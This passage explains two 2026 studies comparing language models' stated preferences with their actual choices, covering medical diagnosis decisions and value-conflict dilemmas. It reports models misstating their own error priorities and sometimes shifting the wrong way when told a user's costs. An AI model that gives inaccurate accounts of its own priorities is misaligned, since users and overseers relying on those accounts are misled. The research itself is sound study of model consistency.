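An agent's choices can also show how it weighs one kind of error against another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had a certain condition. The models could answer yes or no, or defer the decision. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

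To infer preferences from these decisions, the researchers also needed the models' beliefs, so they asked separately for the probability that each patient was ill. If that probability is p, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling illness out: p × the cost of a missed case
- deferring: a fixed cost

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed case 4 and deferring 0.5. The expected penalty is lowest if illness is ruled out when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnosed when it is above 50%, and deferred in between. Yamin and colleagues instead inferred the penalties from each model's decisions, using a logit model to find the values that best explained them. As usual, only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful.

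They then asked the models to state the costs they would use, and counted how many decisions followed from the stated costs and how many from the fitted ones.

| Model | Decisions that fit its stated costs | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from them | The same, after the model was told the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
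| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

All the models overstated how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed case than to avoiding a false alarm, so a hospital that asked one about its priorities would get a misleading answer. Asking about a specific patient didn't reliably help. The weights stated in those answers fitted between 28% and 60% of decisions.

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A very low cost of deferring fits this behaviour well but reveals little about how the model weighs the two errors. For Llama, the inferred costs were hardly better than the ones it gave for specific patients (61% against 60%).

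The results also depend on whether the models acted on the probabilities they stated. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no to whether a patient is ill, and it answers no after putting the probability at 20%. This implies that it treats a missed case as less than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it was actually acting on a probability of 5%, the limit is 19 times. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities and found that the estimated ratios barely changed, but that check would not catch a model whose stated probabilities were always too high.

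The implied preferences also changed with the prompt. Telling a model the true probability of illness should have changed only its beliefs, but the models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but sometimes too little or too far. GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's did so most often. These models all date from 2025 and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a user can't assume that an agent has adopted her priorities just because she stated them.

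### How the format changes the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well the values a model endorses match its choices depends heavily on whether the model may decline to choose. The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to compare pairs of values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they asked it to choose between two actions in each of 3,000 invented dilemmas in which values conflicted. Economists would call both kinds of answer stated. The researchers then ranked the values by each kind of preference and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

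| Could the model answer "equal" or "depends"? | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely, with about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when comparing values in the abstract | Higher in general, with about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the second row, this removed comparisons on which a model had no clear view, so the remaining ones predicted its choices better. That improvement doesn't mean the model became more consistent. In the last row, many models also gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left too few decisive choices for a stable ranking. A correlation near zero there is weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

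A forced choice can hide a neutral view, as in the Moral Machine. "It depends" can be a sensible answer to a general question about privacy and justice, but it is less useful from an agent that has to act. Forced choices are therefore still evidence of what a model will do when it can't defer to a person, though they don't show that its decisions come from a settled ranking of values.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This narrowed the gap slightly for a few models but widened it for many, including all the Claude models tested. In earlier work, Andy Liu and colleagues found that such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A user will probably do better to name the two or three priorities that matter for the task than to give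 an agent a long ranked list.
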